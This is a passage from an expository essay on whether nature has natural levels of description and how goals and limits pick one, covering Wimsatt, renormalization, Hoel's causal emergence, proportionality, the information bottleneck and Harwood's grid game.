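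Wimsatt uses an argument from the economist Herbert Simon about how complex things come to exist to rule out a world with no levels. Simon compared two watchmakers who make watches with 1,000 parts each. Suppose that each time they add a part, there is a 1% chance of an interruption that makes the unfinished piece fall apart. A watchmaker who has to fit all 1,000 parts in one go will need about 2.3 million attempts at adding a part to finish a single watch. One who builds stable units of ten parts, and then joins those units ten at a time, will need about 1,200. Evolution should therefore produce things made of stable units that are made of smaller stable units. This is a good reason to expect levels of some kind, but it doesn't show how wide the gaps between them will be.

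Living things also tend to fill the gaps between levels. Animals evolve to be hard for their predators to predict, and they use any reliable cue they can detect, whatever its level. Larger systems have more ways of interacting, so rules about them have more exceptions. When such connections become dense enough, Wimsatt stops using the term "levels" and speaks of "causal thickets", in which it may be unclear what level something belongs to.

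Nobody has tested Wimsatt's graph. Doing so would require a single measure of predictability that applied equally to molecules and cities. It's also easy to find interactions between things of very different sizes. A five-millimetre louse lives on a thirteen-metre whale, and a planet's gravity holds single molecules in its atmosphere. Wimsatt's argument only requires such interactions to be less common than those between things of similar size, but no one has counted them.

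### Scale separation and renormalization

Physics has the clearest examples of separate levels. They arise when the processes at one level are much smaller and faster than those at the next, which physicists call scale separation. An air molecule at sea level travels less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre between collisions, while audible sounds have wavelengths from about two centimetres to 17 metres. A huge number of collisions therefore happen before the wave changes noticeably. The density, velocity and temperature of the air at each point predict the wave's course almost as well as the microstate would, so they form a nearly closed coarse-graining.

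This gap can narrow. A hundred kilometres up, the air is so thin that a molecule travels roughly ten centimetres between collisions, and an engineer can't treat it as a fluid when calculating its effect on a fist-sized object. The fluid description becomes gradually less accurate with altitude, without failing at any particular height. Even the best-separated levels in physics are therefore separate only under certain conditions.

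The renormalization group is a mathematical method for working out what survives as a description becomes coarser. In the Ising model, the grid of tiny magnets that tend to align with their neighbours, it works as follows:

1. Divide the grid into blocks of three by three.
2. Replace each block with a single magnet that points the way most of the block's magnets do.
3. Work out how strongly these new magnets tend to align with one another.
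4. Repeat the procedure on the new grid.

A tendency to align that starts weak gets weaker with each round until the magnets are independent, and one that starts strong gets stronger until they all point the same way. At one critical strength in between, the rounds eventually stop changing the grid's statistics.

The calculation is simplest for a single row of magnets, where each round just removes every second magnet. This changes the correlation between neighbours from t to t². Starting from 0.9, six rounds reduce it successively to 0.81, 0.66, 0.43, 0.19, 0.03 and 0.001. The correlation fades in the same way as bit A, because each magnet affects the next, like players in a game of telephone.

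In the full grid, the tendency to align can start at any strength in a continuous range, but there are only three kinds of outcome. This is the best case for discreteness that physics offers, and it applies to real materials. As certain magnets warm towards the temperature at which they lose their magnetism, their magnetization shrinks in proportion to the remaining temperature difference raised to a power of about 0.33. The difference in density between a liquid and its vapour shrinks with the same power as they approach the temperature where the two become indistinguishable. The forces between the molecules are unlike those in the magnet, and they could vary continuously without changing the power.

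However, these are discrete kinds of large-scale behaviour, not discrete levels. A physicist can stop after any round, and the method doesn't single out a right block size. When the tendency to align is weak, the distance beyond which magnets have almost no effect on one another gives at least a rough dividing line. At the critical strength there is no such line, and clusters of aligned magnets come in every size, with smaller clusters inside larger ones, so "the clusters" could refer to any of them. This is a physical example of the continuum that Steiner thought possible.

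### Physics as a patchwork

Philosophers of physics have long doubted that theories at different scales fit together neatly, and a 2026 argument against the natural abstraction hypothesis is based on these doubts. According to this argument, physics is a patchwork of theories that each work in a limited range of conditions. Classical mechanics works for things that are much slower than light and large enough for quantum effects to be negligible. Outside that range physicists need relativity, quantum mechanics or both, and they have no established theory for conditions where gravity and quantum effects both matter.

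The argument also relies on the limits that connect neighbouring theories. When one theory turns into another as some quantity shrinks to zero, the limit is often singular, meaning that what happens at zero differs in kind from what happens just above it. For example, the theory that treats light as rays should be the limit of wave theory as the wavelength shrinks to zero. But where rays bunch together, as in the bright lines on the floor of a swimming pool, ray theory gives an infinite brightness, while real light has a finite brightness and a pattern of fine fringes. The philosopher Robert Batterman argues that explaining these fringes takes both theories, because rays alone can't produce them but do determine where in the wave pattern they appear.

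Other limits in physics are similar. As quantum effects become small relative to a system, the interference patterns oscillate faster and faster rather than fading away, and physicists have to average over them to recover classical behaviour. Newton's theory of gravity has a single "now" for the whole universe, while general relativity has none, however slowly things move.

If this is right, there may be no single description of the world for all observers to converge on, and concepts learned at one scale may not carry over to another. The argument also applies to the renormalization group, where someone must choose how to group the magnets and how far to take the procedure. On this view, the natural levels appear only after people have made those choices.

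The patchwork argument weakens the case for one seamless description of the world, but it doesn't show that levels blend into one another. If anything, singular limits make theories more distinct, because a ray is a different kind of thing from a wave. Overlaps such as the fringes are real but small. The complaint about grouping also seems overstated, since five-by-five blocks give the same critical power as three-by-three blocks. Grouping magnets from random places would ruin the result, but Wentworth already excludes such groupings because they ignore which things are near each other.

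### From molecules to ecosystems

Whether levels are separate has to be judged domain by domain. Atoms are the clearest case of a separate level. Wimsatt notes that they come in types with a definite composition and, in principle, a complete list of possible states. They also have a large energy gap between their lowest state and the next. For hydrogen, this gap is about 400 times the typical thermal energy at room temperature, so ordinary collisions leave the atom's internal state unchanged and chemists can treat it as a unit.

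Small molecules are almost as well defined. Every water molecule, for example, has two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom. Large molecules can be less well defined. A piece of plastic contains chains of many different lengths, and no single length separates short chains from long ones.

In living things the evidence is mixed. The usual sequence runs from cells to tissues, organs, organisms, populations and ecosystems, with each made of the one before. Potochnik and McGill (2012) argue in *The Limitations of Hierarchical Organization* that things are not built this way. Tissues contain both cells and the large molecules that hold them together. People are made of organ systems, but also of blood cells that carry oxygen individually, and a single-celled organism isn't made of cells. One property can also depend on things at several levels. Camouflage, for example, may come from pigmented cells,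 the shape of the body or material the animal picks up from its surroundings.

These examples refute the idea of a universal ladder of levels. They are less of a problem for Wimsatt's peaks, because something can behave predictably as a unit whatever its mix of parts. A cell, for example, has a membrane that keeps much of its chemistry apart from its surroundings. Organisms are often clearly separate from their surroundings too, but they don't form a peak at any particular size. A large whale is about ten million times as long as a bacterium, and there are organisms at nearly every size between them.

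Populations and ecosystems have the weakest peaks. Their types often have no fixed composition. Wimsatt points out that marsupial and placental "squirrels" are only distantly related but live in similar ways. He thinks the way they live is probably a better guide to most of their behaviour than their ancestry. So "squirrel" is a useful abstraction at this level, although its boundaries are harder to state than those of "hydrogen".

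Ecologists also disagree about whether to look for explanations in the dynamics of populations, the physiology and behaviour of individuals, or chemistry and physics. When McGill presented work on large-scale patterns at a seminar, a prominent ecologist replied that "if it is not based in population processes, it is not science". Potochnik and McGill would rather give up discrete levels and ask at what scale each causal process operates. Where several processes operate at similar scales, ecologists could still speak of "quasi levels", without assuming that everything in nature belongs to one.

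Some ecosystems have clear edges. A lake has a shore, and most of what happens to its fish depends on other things in the lake. A forest is often harder to mark off. When ecologists survey ten times as much land, they typically find somewhat less than twice as many species. The number usually keeps rising from small plots to whole regions, without a sharp break where one ecosystem ends. The forestry service could therefore expect its system to tell a tree from a forest after a few examples, but if it wanted the system to protect the ecosystem, it would also have to specify how much land to include.

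## Whether one level is best whatever the purpose

Even when levels are clearly separate, we need a way to choose between them. One possible rule is to always use the highest of Wimsatt's peaks, but nobody has measured their heights. Other methods also rank descriptions of a system without considering what anyone wants to know about it. If one of these methods worked, the forestry service wouldn't have to say whether it meant the trees or the ecosystem, because the forest alone would determine which level was better.

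### Closed coarse-grainings

A coarse-graining is closed if its own past predicts its future as well as the microstate would. Rosas and colleagues illustrate this with the Ehrenfest model, a toy gas in two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with a fixed probability. The microstate records which chamber each molecule is in. The number of molecules on the left is a closed coarse-graining, because the chance that it goes up or down depends only on that number. If 30 of 40 molecules are on the left, the chosen molecule has a 75% chance of being on the left, whichever 30 they are.

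Closure has practical value. Someone who wants to control the number of molecules on the left can do so as well as possible by setting that number and ignoring which molecules are where. In some models of how refugees move between camps, the number of people at each camp is also closed, so a simulation can track those numbers instead of every person without losing accuracy.

In a system whose next state depends only on the present one, a coarse-graining is closed if all the microstates in a group have the same chance of moving to any given group. Most coarse-grainings fail this test. With 40 molecules, grouping microstates by whether more than half the molecules are on the left fails, because a single step can eliminate a majority of 21 but not one of 30.

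The test excludes a lot, but many levels still pass it. In the Ehrenfest model, we could choose any subset of the molecules and count how many of those are on the left, and that count would be closed for the same reason. With 40 molecules there are more than a trillion subsets. Physicists care about the count for the whole gas, but it is no more closed than the others.

A smaller system can be worked through completely. Suppose that two independent bits, A and B, flip at each step with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3. There are four microstates and 15 ways of grouping them, of which exactly five are closed:

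| Description | Chance of changing at each step | Information about its own next value |
|---|---|---|
| Both bits | 37% | 0.65 bits |
| A alone | 10% | 0.53 bits |
| B alone | 30% | 0.12 bits |
| Whether A and B differ | 34% | 0.08 bits |
| A single group | 0% | 0 bits |

Neither A alone nor B alone is coarser than the other. The description that records only whether A and B differ is closed too, because it changes when exactly one of them flips, which happens with probability 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.34 from every microstate. This description determines whether the light is on if the bits are the positions of the switches at the top and bottom of a staircase, but nobody would have a name for it if they record whether two unrelated machines in different cities are running.

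Rosas and colleagues show that the closed coarse-grainings of a system form a lattice, a partial order in which any two members have a unique nearest member at least as coarse as both and a unique nearest member at least as fine as both. Here, the description by both bits is at the bottom, the single group is at the top, and the other three are side by side between them. The lattice doesn't rank those three against one another.

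Closed descriptions can also be nested. Rosas and colleagues consider a walker who moves at random around a network made up of tight communities, for example two with 10 nodes and three with 20. If all links within communities have one strength and all links between them have another, the walker's current community is a closed description, and so is the size of that community, which is coarser.

The common refinement of two closed descriptions is the coarsest partition that keeps every distinction either one makes, and it may not be closed. Suppose one screen shows a new random bit at each step, and a second screen shows either the same bit or its opposite, depending on a hidden bit drawn at random one step earlier. Even the microstate doesn't help predict what either screen alone will show next, so each is closed. But the hidden bit determines whether the two screens will match at the next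 step, and it can't be predicted from what they have shown so far, so a closed description of both screens has to include it.

As the screens show, a closed description can be worthless. Rosas and colleagues recognize this problem, and also that two exact copies of the same process would count as two levels. They therefore work out the simplest machine that could produce each description's behaviour, and treat descriptions with equivalent machines as one. Pure noise then counts for no more than the single group, and copies merge. This is an improvement, but A, B and whether they differ are not copies of one another, so all three remain, as do the trillion counts in the toy gas.

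One could also rank closed descriptions by how much they predict about their own future. The full microstate then always comes first, as in the table, because no summary can contain more information about its own future than the microstate contains about the future of the whole system. Ranking by how often the prediction comes true puts the single group first instead. Neither ranking puts an intermediate level first, so closure leaves many levels and no way to choose among them.

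### Effective information

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that closure shows only that a description is valid, not that it adds anything, and he has proposed a score that can be highest at an intermediate level. In his theory of causal emergence, a coarse description can capture a system's causes and effects better than the finest one. For example, the exact positions of the molecules in a room are enough to predict what a thermostat will read, but they aren't necessary, because countless other arrangements would produce the same reading. The room's temperature is both sufficient and necessary for that reading.

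The score is called effective information, and it is based on an imagined experiment. An experimenter repeatedly sets a system to one of its n states, choosing each equally often, and observes which state comes next. Effective information is how much the observed state reveals, on average, about the state that the experimenter set. The formula in Hoel's *When the map is better than the territory* (2016) is:

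EI = (1/n) Σᵢ D(Pᵢ ‖ P̄)

Pᵢ is the probability distribution of the next state after the experimenter sets state i, and P̄ is the average of these n distributions. D(Pᵢ ‖ P̄) = Σⱼ Pᵢ(j) log₂(Pᵢ(j)/P̄(j)) measures in bits how much Pᵢ differs from that average. The score is highest when every state leads reliably to a different successor. Both noise and convergence, where several states lead to the same successor, lower it.

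Suppose a system has four states. From states 1, 2 and 3 it moves to any of those three with equal probability, and from state 4 it always returns to state 4. Averaging the next-state distributions of all four states gives each state a probability of one quarter. The difference from this average is log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits, for each of the first three states, and log₂ 4, or 2 bits, for the fourth. The effective information is the mean of these differences, (3 × 0.415 + 2)/4, or about 0.81 bits. If we group the first three states into one, each of the two resulting states always leads to itself, and the effective information rises to 1 bit.

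| Grouping | Number of states | Effective information | Share of the maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.81 bits | 0.41 |
| States 1 and 2 together | 3 | 0.92 bits | 0.58 |
| States 1, 2 and 3 together | 2 | 1 bit | 1 |

The last column, which Hoel calls effectiveness, is the score divided by log₂ n, the maximum score for a system with n states. Grouping reduces this maximum from 2 bits to 1, but it removes so much noise that the score still rises.

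Throwing away detail can increase information because grouping changes the experiment. The experimenter sets state 4 in a quarter of the trials when there are four states, but in half of them when there are two. Keeping to a quarter after grouping would leave the score at 0.81 bits, and setting state 4 half the time without grouping would raise it to 1 bit. For any fixed way of choosing which microstates to set, grouping can't raise the score. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022), which defends the theory, accepts that the overall score doesn't rise if the states occur as often as they do when nobody intervenes. It credits the computer scientist Scott Aaronson with raising this as a possible criticism.

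Hoel sees the change of experiment as central to the theory. He compares a system to a noisy communication channel, which has a maximum rate of reliable transmission, or capacity, that senders can reach only by choosing their signals well. A coarse description is like a code that uses more of this capacity. He answers the objection that the experimenter imposes the choice by saying that nature may also set a system's states in some regular pattern, which could match a coarse description. That seems right, but it means that the best level depends on what usually acts on the system, and so depends partly on people if they are what usually acts on it.

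The best level can also depend on how precisely someone can act. *Causal Geometry* (2020) compares a dimmer with an ordinary light switch. If someone can set the dimmer and measure the light precisely, the dimmer has more effective information than the switch, which has 1 bit. As errors in setting and measuring grow, the intermediate positions become useless, and eventually the switch has more effective information.

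Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, objects that the theory doesn't identify any new causal power at the higher level. An experimenter who puts the system into the group of three states has to put it into one of those states, so an intervention on the group is just an intervention on a microstate under a different description. He still thinks the score is useful for finding what Daniel Dennett called real patterns, regularities that allow a more efficient description than a list of every detail. Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, similarly says that even the most orthodox reductionist would use higher levels to make predictions. These objections don't matter much here, since a neutral ranking of descriptions would be enough to choose a level.

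Eberhardt and Lee raise a more damaging objection, which the survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) summarizes. The theory doesn't restrict which states can be grouped, so the effect of intervening on a group may be ambiguous. Suppose state 1 now has a 10% chance of moving to state 4, while states 2 and 3 still never move there. Grouping the first three states still scores highest of all 15 groupings, with 0.89 bits against 0.73 for the full description. But the effect of putting the system into that group now depends on which of the three states it is in, so the grouping is no longer closed.

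When an experimenter groups time steps as well as states, the result can also depend on which they group first. They make all the states in a group equally common at the start, but those states may not be equally common a step later. Applying the grouped description twice can then give the wrong prediction for two steps.

The score also gives a strange result for the two flipping bits. The full description scores highest, at 0.65 bits, because the noise affects all four microstates in the same way. Hoel notes that grouping can't help in symmetrical systems of this kind. Someone who chose a level by this score would therefore have to track B even if they were interested only in A, which B doesn't affect.

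### Credit for several levels

In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) revises the theory. He accepts that the original identified only one level, although brains and computers seem to work at several, and that it relied on setting every state equally often. It also missed some clear cases of causal emergence. Suppose eight states form two blocks of four, and the system moves at random within whichever block it is in. Grouping each block into a single state removes all the noise, but effective information stays at 1 bit.

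The revised theory therefore uses effectiveness, which in this case rises from one third to 1. Hoel still recommends setting every state equally often, but he shows that coarse descriptions can gain effectiveness without this assumption. Using effectiveness also reverses the original theory's ranking of the descriptions of the two flipping bits, since A alone has an effectiveness of 0.53 and the full description has only 0.32.

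The new version scores every grouping of states instead of picking a single best one. In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) compare each grouping's effectiveness with the highest effectiveness among all the finer groupings that could be merged into it, and credit the grouping with any excess. In the four-state example, the full description gets 0.41, each of the three groupings that merge two of the first three states gets 0.17, and the grouping that merges all three gets 0.42. The other ten groupings get nothing.

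A system with eight states has 4,140 possible groupings. Jansma and Hoel find that usually only a small proportion of a system's groupings get credit, but these can be at many levels. Some systems are "top-heavy", with most of the credit going to coarse groupings, while others are "bottom-heavy". One of their examples has five states. One is a starting state, two form a cycle, and two are where the system can end up. Five of the 52 possible groupings get credit, and the largest share goes to the one that divides the states into these three kinds.

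They also grew networks of 40 states, adding one state at a time. Most of the credit went to fine groupings when new states had only a weak tendency to link to states that already had many links, and to coarse groupings when that tendency was very strong. In between, when the chance of a new link to a state was roughly proportional to the number of links it already had, no single level dominated, but some groupings got much more credit than others at the same level.

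A system can also be designed to have one favoured level. Jansma and Hoel designed small systems with 877 possible groupings, of which only one coarse grouping adds anything. So some systems may have a single best coarse level by this measure, but there is no reason to expect one in a system that nobody designed to have it.

The original score usually selects one level, but only after someone has decided what the finest states are and how often to set each of them. The revised theory generally leaves several levels, each with a share of the credit, but those shares don't determine which level to use. In the four-state example, someone who wants to know whether the system will leave state 4 needs only the coarsest credited description, however much credit the full description has.

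### Proportionality in explanation

Philosophers have mostly approached the choice of level by asking what makes a good explanation. In the 1970s, Hilary Putnam gave the example of a board with two holes, one an inch square and the other round and an inch across. A rigid cubical peg slightly less than an inch wide goes through the square hole but not the round one. In principle, someone could calculate this from the positions and interactions of all the particles in the peg and the board. Putnam thought the real explanation was geometrical. The face of the peg fits inside the square, but its diagonal is wider than the round hole. The same is true of any rigid peg of that size and shape, whether wood or steel, which the calculation about particles doesn't make clear.

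In 1992, Stephen Yablo developed a more exact version of this idea, which he called proportionality. Suppose a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was enough to make the pigeon peck, but being crimson would have been enough too. Its being coloured was not enough, because the pigeon ignores blue triangles. Its being red is therefore the proportionate cause, with neither too much detail nor too little.

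Robertson and Wilson (2024), in *Levels of Explanation*, report that philosophers of explanation have gradually come to agree that the best explanations need not be at the most fundamental level. One reason is proportionality, and others are that higher-level explanations can be deeper, more abstract or easier to calculate with. These advantages don't always go together, since the most proportionate explanation of an event might be very hard to calculate with.

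Partitions give one way to state proportionality. Suppose the possible causes are all the shades the triangle might have been, and the effect is pecking. Two shades belong in the same group if the pigeon is equally likely to peck at either. These groups form the coarsest partition that predicts the effect as well as the full list of shades does, and there is only one such partition. For this pigeon, it separates reds from all other shades, while for a pigeon that had learned to peck only at scarlet, it would separate scarlet from the rest.

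Rosas and colleagues use the same construction when they group a system's past states by what they predict about a coarse-graining's future. The coarse-graining is closed if that grouping needs no details beyond those in the coarse-graining's own past. A closed description is therefore enough to answer questions about its own future. This helps explain why a system can have so many closed descriptions, since each is adequate for a different set of questions.

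The proportionate level changes with the effect to be explained. If the pigeon pecks faster at brighter reds, an explanation of its speed has to distinguish scarlet from crimson. Robertson and Wilson similarly argue that a "why" question can have several correct answers, and that context helps determine what is being asked. In their example, a lightning strike and a discarded match are rival explanations of a bushfire, because it is very unlikely that both started it. But a lightning strike and the effect of climate change on extreme weather are not rivals, because one explains the fire at the level of weather and the other at the level of climate.

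They also describe a child who understands the answer to a question but frowns and asks it again. She wants an explanation at another level, and more detail at the first level won't help. If so, we only need to find out what the person asking about the fire wants to know, not which single level is best for explaining it.

The philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall objects that proportionality presupposes a choice of variables, even when the effect is fixed. Suppose the variable for the triangle's colour has only two possible values, scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so the variable includes no differences that are irrelevant to the pecking. Scarlet is then as proportionate as red was. Crimson would also have made the pigeon peck, but that counts against scarlet only if crimson should have been one of the variable's values, which proportionality doesn't establish.

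Requiring the list to cover every possibility would exclude this variable, but the proportionate cause would then explain hardly anything. An electric current in the right part of the brain might also make the pigeon peck, so the proportionate cause would become "a red target, or a current in that part of the brain, or anything else that makes the pigeon peck". To avoid this, somebody has to decide which possibilities are worth considering.

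The same gap appears in computer science. Xia and Bareinboim (2024) note in *Neural Causal Abstractions* that existing definitions of causal abstraction can be used to test whether a given high-level model is an abstraction of a given low-level one, but don't supply either model. Their method learns high-level models from data and some prior information about the system's structure.

One of their examples is a study of how restaurant meals affect customers' body mass. A food scientist proposes replacing the grams of carbohydrate, fat and protein in each meal with a calorie total, counting 4 calories for each gram of carbohydrate or protein and 9 for each gram of fat. Nine grams of carbohydrate then count the same as four grams of fat. The calorie total is the proportionate level if food affects body mass only through its calories. But someone studying blood sugar would need to keep carbohydrate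 separate, because it raises blood sugar much more than fat does.

### From a question to a level

Closure becomes much more useful when combined with a question. We first group the microstates by their answer to the question, such as "both bits are 1" or "at least one is 0". We then split any group whose members have different chances of moving to any of the groups, keeping members with the same chances together, and repeat until nothing more splits. The result is always the coarsest closed description that contains the answer to the question, so it can predict that answer at every later step as well as the microstate could.

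For the two flipping bits, the procedure gives different results for different questions:

- Someone who wants to know whether A will be 1 needs only A.
- Someone who wants to know whether the bits will differ needs only to know whether they differ now, and doesn't need to know the value of either.
- Someone who wants to know whether both will be 1 needs both bits. The three other microstates have chances of 3%, 7% and 27% of leading to that state, so they can't stay in one group.

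This gives one level for each question. That level depends on the finest states in the model and on how they change, just as proportionality depends on the list of possible causes. But two people who used the same model and asked the same question would have to arrive at the same level, whatever else they cared about.

Real systems seldom have exactly closed descriptions, so someone also has to decide how much error to accept. Otherwise, the full procedure could keep splitting groups until it reached the microstate. If the members of a group lead to only slightly different outcomes, splitting the group may not be worthwhile. For example, a forester who wants to know whether a particular oak will survive a drought may need to know about its roots and the soil around them. A forester who wants to predict roughly how many species will live in the forest in fifty years can probably leave out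 the condition of any single oak.

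## How goals and limits pick a level

The forester watching one oak and the forester counting species need different levels because they are predicting different things. A purpose also determines how much accuracy is worth the memory, time or effort it takes. Two foresters counting species may need different levels if one has a day for the survey and the other has a year.

### A purpose as a set of questions

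Wentworth represents a purpose as a set of queries in *What is Abstraction?*. Each query is a statement that someone might want to know the truth of, and the abstract model is equivalent to a list of the statements' probabilities. For example, someone who hears that a friend is going to play tennis will think it more likely that the friend will hit a fuzzy ball in the next hour, and less likely that the friend will answer the phone. The word "tennis" is enough for these queries, although it leaves out the court, the opponent and the make of racket.

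Such a list partitions the microstates, grouping two together if every statement on the list has the same probability under both. Adding a statement can split groups but never merge them, so a longer list gives the same level or a finer one.

A reader compared abstraction to music compression, which discards sounds that humans hear poorly. A listener with different ears would need a different file. Someone replied that the shortest exact description of a thing doesn't depend on anyone's goals, and that summaries made for different goals can often reuse the methods of exact compression, such as giving the most common letters in a text the shortest codes. That is true, but such a code doesn't help an editor decide which paragraphs to cut.

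### The information bottleneck

A list of queries determines what to predict but says nothing about cost. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, deal with both. Let X be the full description of something, T a summary of it, and Y whatever someone wants to predict. The method looks for the rule for turning X into T that minimizes

I(X;T) − βI(T;Y)

The first term is the number of bits the summary keeps about the full description, and I(T;Y) is the number of bits it provides about Y. The number β is how many bits of summary someone is willing to store to gain one more bit about Y.

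A goal can determine the choice of Y. If X is a recording of speech, Y could be the words or the identity of the speaker. A transcript is far smaller than the recording and keeps all the words, but it is hard to identify the speaker from it.

Goals and limits both affect the choice of level through β. When β is zero, the best summary puts everything in a single group. As β goes to infinity, the best summary comes to keep every distinction that affects Y, however slightly, and no others. For the pigeon, this gives the same partition as proportionality did, with reds in one group and all other colours in another.

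Between these extremes, the best summary may assign a state to a group only with some probability:

p(t|x) = p(t) exp[−β D(p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t))] / Z(x, β)

Z makes the probabilities add up to one, and D measures how much the predictions about Y from state x differ from those from group t. A state is most likely to join a large group whose members have similar implications for Y, and a higher β makes the sorting stricter. The equation is circular because the groups' predictions depend on which states are in them. Tishby and colleagues solve it by repeatedly updating the assignments and then the predictions. This always settles on an answer, but the answer can depend on the starting point.

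The two flipping bits from the discussion of closure show what happens as β rises. At each step, A flips with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.3. Let X be their present values and Y their next values:

| β | What the best summary tracks | Bits kept about the present | Bits provided about the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | A, with about 5% errors | 0.69 | 0.41 |
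| 5 | A, almost exactly | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 10 | A almost exactly, and B with about 5% errors | 1.74 | 0.63 |
| No limit | Both bits exactly | 2 | 0.65 |

The number of groups increases in steps as β rises. Suppose the summary gives only a faint hint about A, correct slightly more than half the time. The correlation between A's present and next values is 0.8, so the hint can provide at most 0.8² = 0.64 bits about the next step for each bit it uses. If β is below 1/0.64, or about 1.56, even the faintest hint isn't worth the bits it uses, and all the states stay in one group. Just above that value, a faint hint becomes worthwhile and the group splits in two. The correlation for B is only 0.4, so the next split comes at 1/0.4² = 6.25.

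When β is between 1.56 and 6.25, the best summary tracks A and ignores B. When a group splits, the new groups are almost identical at first and move apart as β rises, which is why Tishby and colleagues describe the splits as phase transitions. If a system had thousands of features whose reliability varied evenly, the splits would come so close together that each summary would be best over only a narrow range of β, just as evenly spread rates of fading left no plateaus in the game of telephone.

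Changing Y has a different effect from changing β. For someone who only wants to know whether the two bits will differ at the next step, nothing is worth keeping until β reaches about 9.8. Above that, the best summary tracks whether they differ now. It doesn't track A alone at any value of β, so more memory would never lead this person to the summary that suits someone interested in A.

### Decisions with limited capacity

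People usually want to do something about the world as well as predict it. Genewein and Braun (2013), in *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities*, use rate-distortion theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with compression when some errors are acceptable. Their decision-maker observes a situation, chooses an action, and maximizes

average utility − (1/β) I(situation; action)

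The second term penalizes making actions depend on the situation. It is zero for a decision-maker who does the same thing every time.

Their first example has two tasks and three actions worth considering. One action earns 1 in the first task and 0 in the second, another earns 0 and 1, and the third earns 0.7 in both. The same numbers would fit a person choosing between boots for rain, sandals for sun, and trainers that are passable in either. If getting information uses up little utility, the person checks the weather and always wears the right shoes. As each bit uses up more utility, the person makes more mistakes, and at a little under 0.4 units per bit, abruptly switches to wearing trainers every day. Just before the switch, the person still wears the right shoes about 86% of the time, and just after it, no longer treats "rain" and "sun" as separate categories.

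Categories can also merge when nothing is lost. In a second example, the decision-maker colours squares on a three-by-three grid. The first task gives a point for each black square, provided that at least one row and one column stay white, so the nine best patterns each have four black squares. The second task gives four points for any of the 126 patterns with exactly four black squares, which include those nine. The third task gives a point for each black square if their number is even, so its best patterns have eight. Even a decision-maker with plenty of capacity uses the same nine patterns for the first two tasks, so it doesn't need to tell those tasks apart. One with little capacity uses those nine for all three tasks and gives up half the points available in the third.

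Genewein and Braun note that small samples and noisy measurements impose the same kind of limit as a lack of computing power. But they omit the effort of working out which actions to have ready, and that effort helps explain what people do.

### Two goals on one grid

In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Alfred Harwood describes a game that isolates the effect of goals. An agent sees the whole of a six-by-six grid of black and white cells, moves a cursor one cell at a time and can flip the colour of the cell under the cursor. An agent with plenty of memory could store separate instructions for all 36 cells, but one limited to a short program has to group them.

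Suppose one agent scores a point for every black cell in the top half and every white cell in the bottom half. Its program needs to track only which half the cursor is in. A second agent has the same senses and memory, but scores a point for every white cell on the outer rim and every black cell in the central four-by-four square. Its program needs to distinguish only the rim from the centre. Neither agent's abstraction is useful for the other's goal. Each half of the grid contains ten rim cells and eight central ones, so knowing which half a cell is in doesn't help in guessing whether it is on the rim, or vice versa.

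An agent that might have to pursue either goal needs the common refinement of the two groupings, which has four regions:

| Region | Number of cells | Colour for the first goal | Colour for the second goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top rim | 10 | Black | White |
| Top centre | 8 | Black | Black |
| Bottom rim | 10 | White | White |
| Bottom centre | 8 | White | Black |

An agent that adds the two scores together needs only two groups of cells, one of 8 and one of 28. Either colour earns one point in the top rim and the bottom centre, so the agent can make the top centre black and everything else white. These two groups match neither of the original groupings. A fixed mixture of goals is itself a goal, with its own best level. The agent needs the common refinement when it has to be ready for either goal without knowing which it will be.

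An abstraction that has to serve more goals soon has to keep every detail. Each new goal of this type can split every existing region in two. Three goals can distinguish the six columns, because three black-or-white choices have eight combinations, and three more can distinguish the six rows. Six well-chosen goals therefore put every cell in its own region, so an abstraction that had to serve every possible goal would be the microstate.

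However, whether an agent with many possible goals can keep a coarse description depends less on the number of goals than on whether they share the same boundaries. For example, there are 16 goals that each assign one colour to each of the four regions, and an agent that might have any of them still needs only the four regions.

*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) offers another way to prepare for unknown goals. It analyses agents that learn by maximizing empowerment, a measure of how much their actions can influence what happens next. Under certain conditions, such agents represent only the features relevant to control, before anyone gives them a task. They would ignore a lot of irrelevant detail in many environments, but none in Harwood's grid, because the agent can flip any cell.

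Harwood uses the game in a wider argument against the natural abstraction hypothesis. The game is an unusually hard case for the hypothesis because its cells are independent. Apart from the cells' positions, the environment provides no reason to group one with another, so the goal has to determine the grouping.

### Pressure and a single particle

In a gas, by contrast, the environment seems to determine the useful level of description almost entirely. Martín Soto, who also works on AI alignment, debated with Wentworth whether even the standard summary of a gas depends on goals. Soto suggested that pressure is a useful abstraction because people care about large-scale patterns. Someone who cared only about the position of one particle would want to group microstates by that position. They couldn't learn the position from the pressure, so this grouping seems unrelated to pressure.

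Wentworth answered that the person needs to predict where the particle will be later from what they can observe now. If we model air molecules as tiny billiard balls, each collision multiplies a small error in a molecule's course by very roughly a hundred. An error of 10⁻³⁰ metres, far smaller than an atomic nucleus, would grow to the width of a molecule after about ten collisions, which take little more than a billionth of a second. No realistic measurement of the molecules would therefore help predict the particle's position much later. The best available predictors are pressure, volume and temperature, the same summary that someone interested in the whole gas would use.

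"Much later" matters because the molecule's exact path becomes unpredictable almost at once, but its rough position stays predictable for longer. In still air at sea level, a molecule typically wanders only about a centimetre in a second. If someone could mark one molecule in a box ten centimetres across, its last known position would help them find it for a minute or so. They would still need the pressure and temperature to judge how far it had gone, since at a given temperature, halving the pressure doubles the average squared distance a molecule wanders in a given time. Pressure is therefore useful throughout, but it isn't enough on its own for the first minute or so.

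Wentworth allowed one exception, for someone who cared only about, say, the tenth significant digit of the particle's position. That person could only guess the digit, so the best summary of the gas for them would be empty. Less extreme goals can also lead people to throw away information. For example, someone who wants to know whether a tank will burst may need its pressure but not the number of molecules in it.

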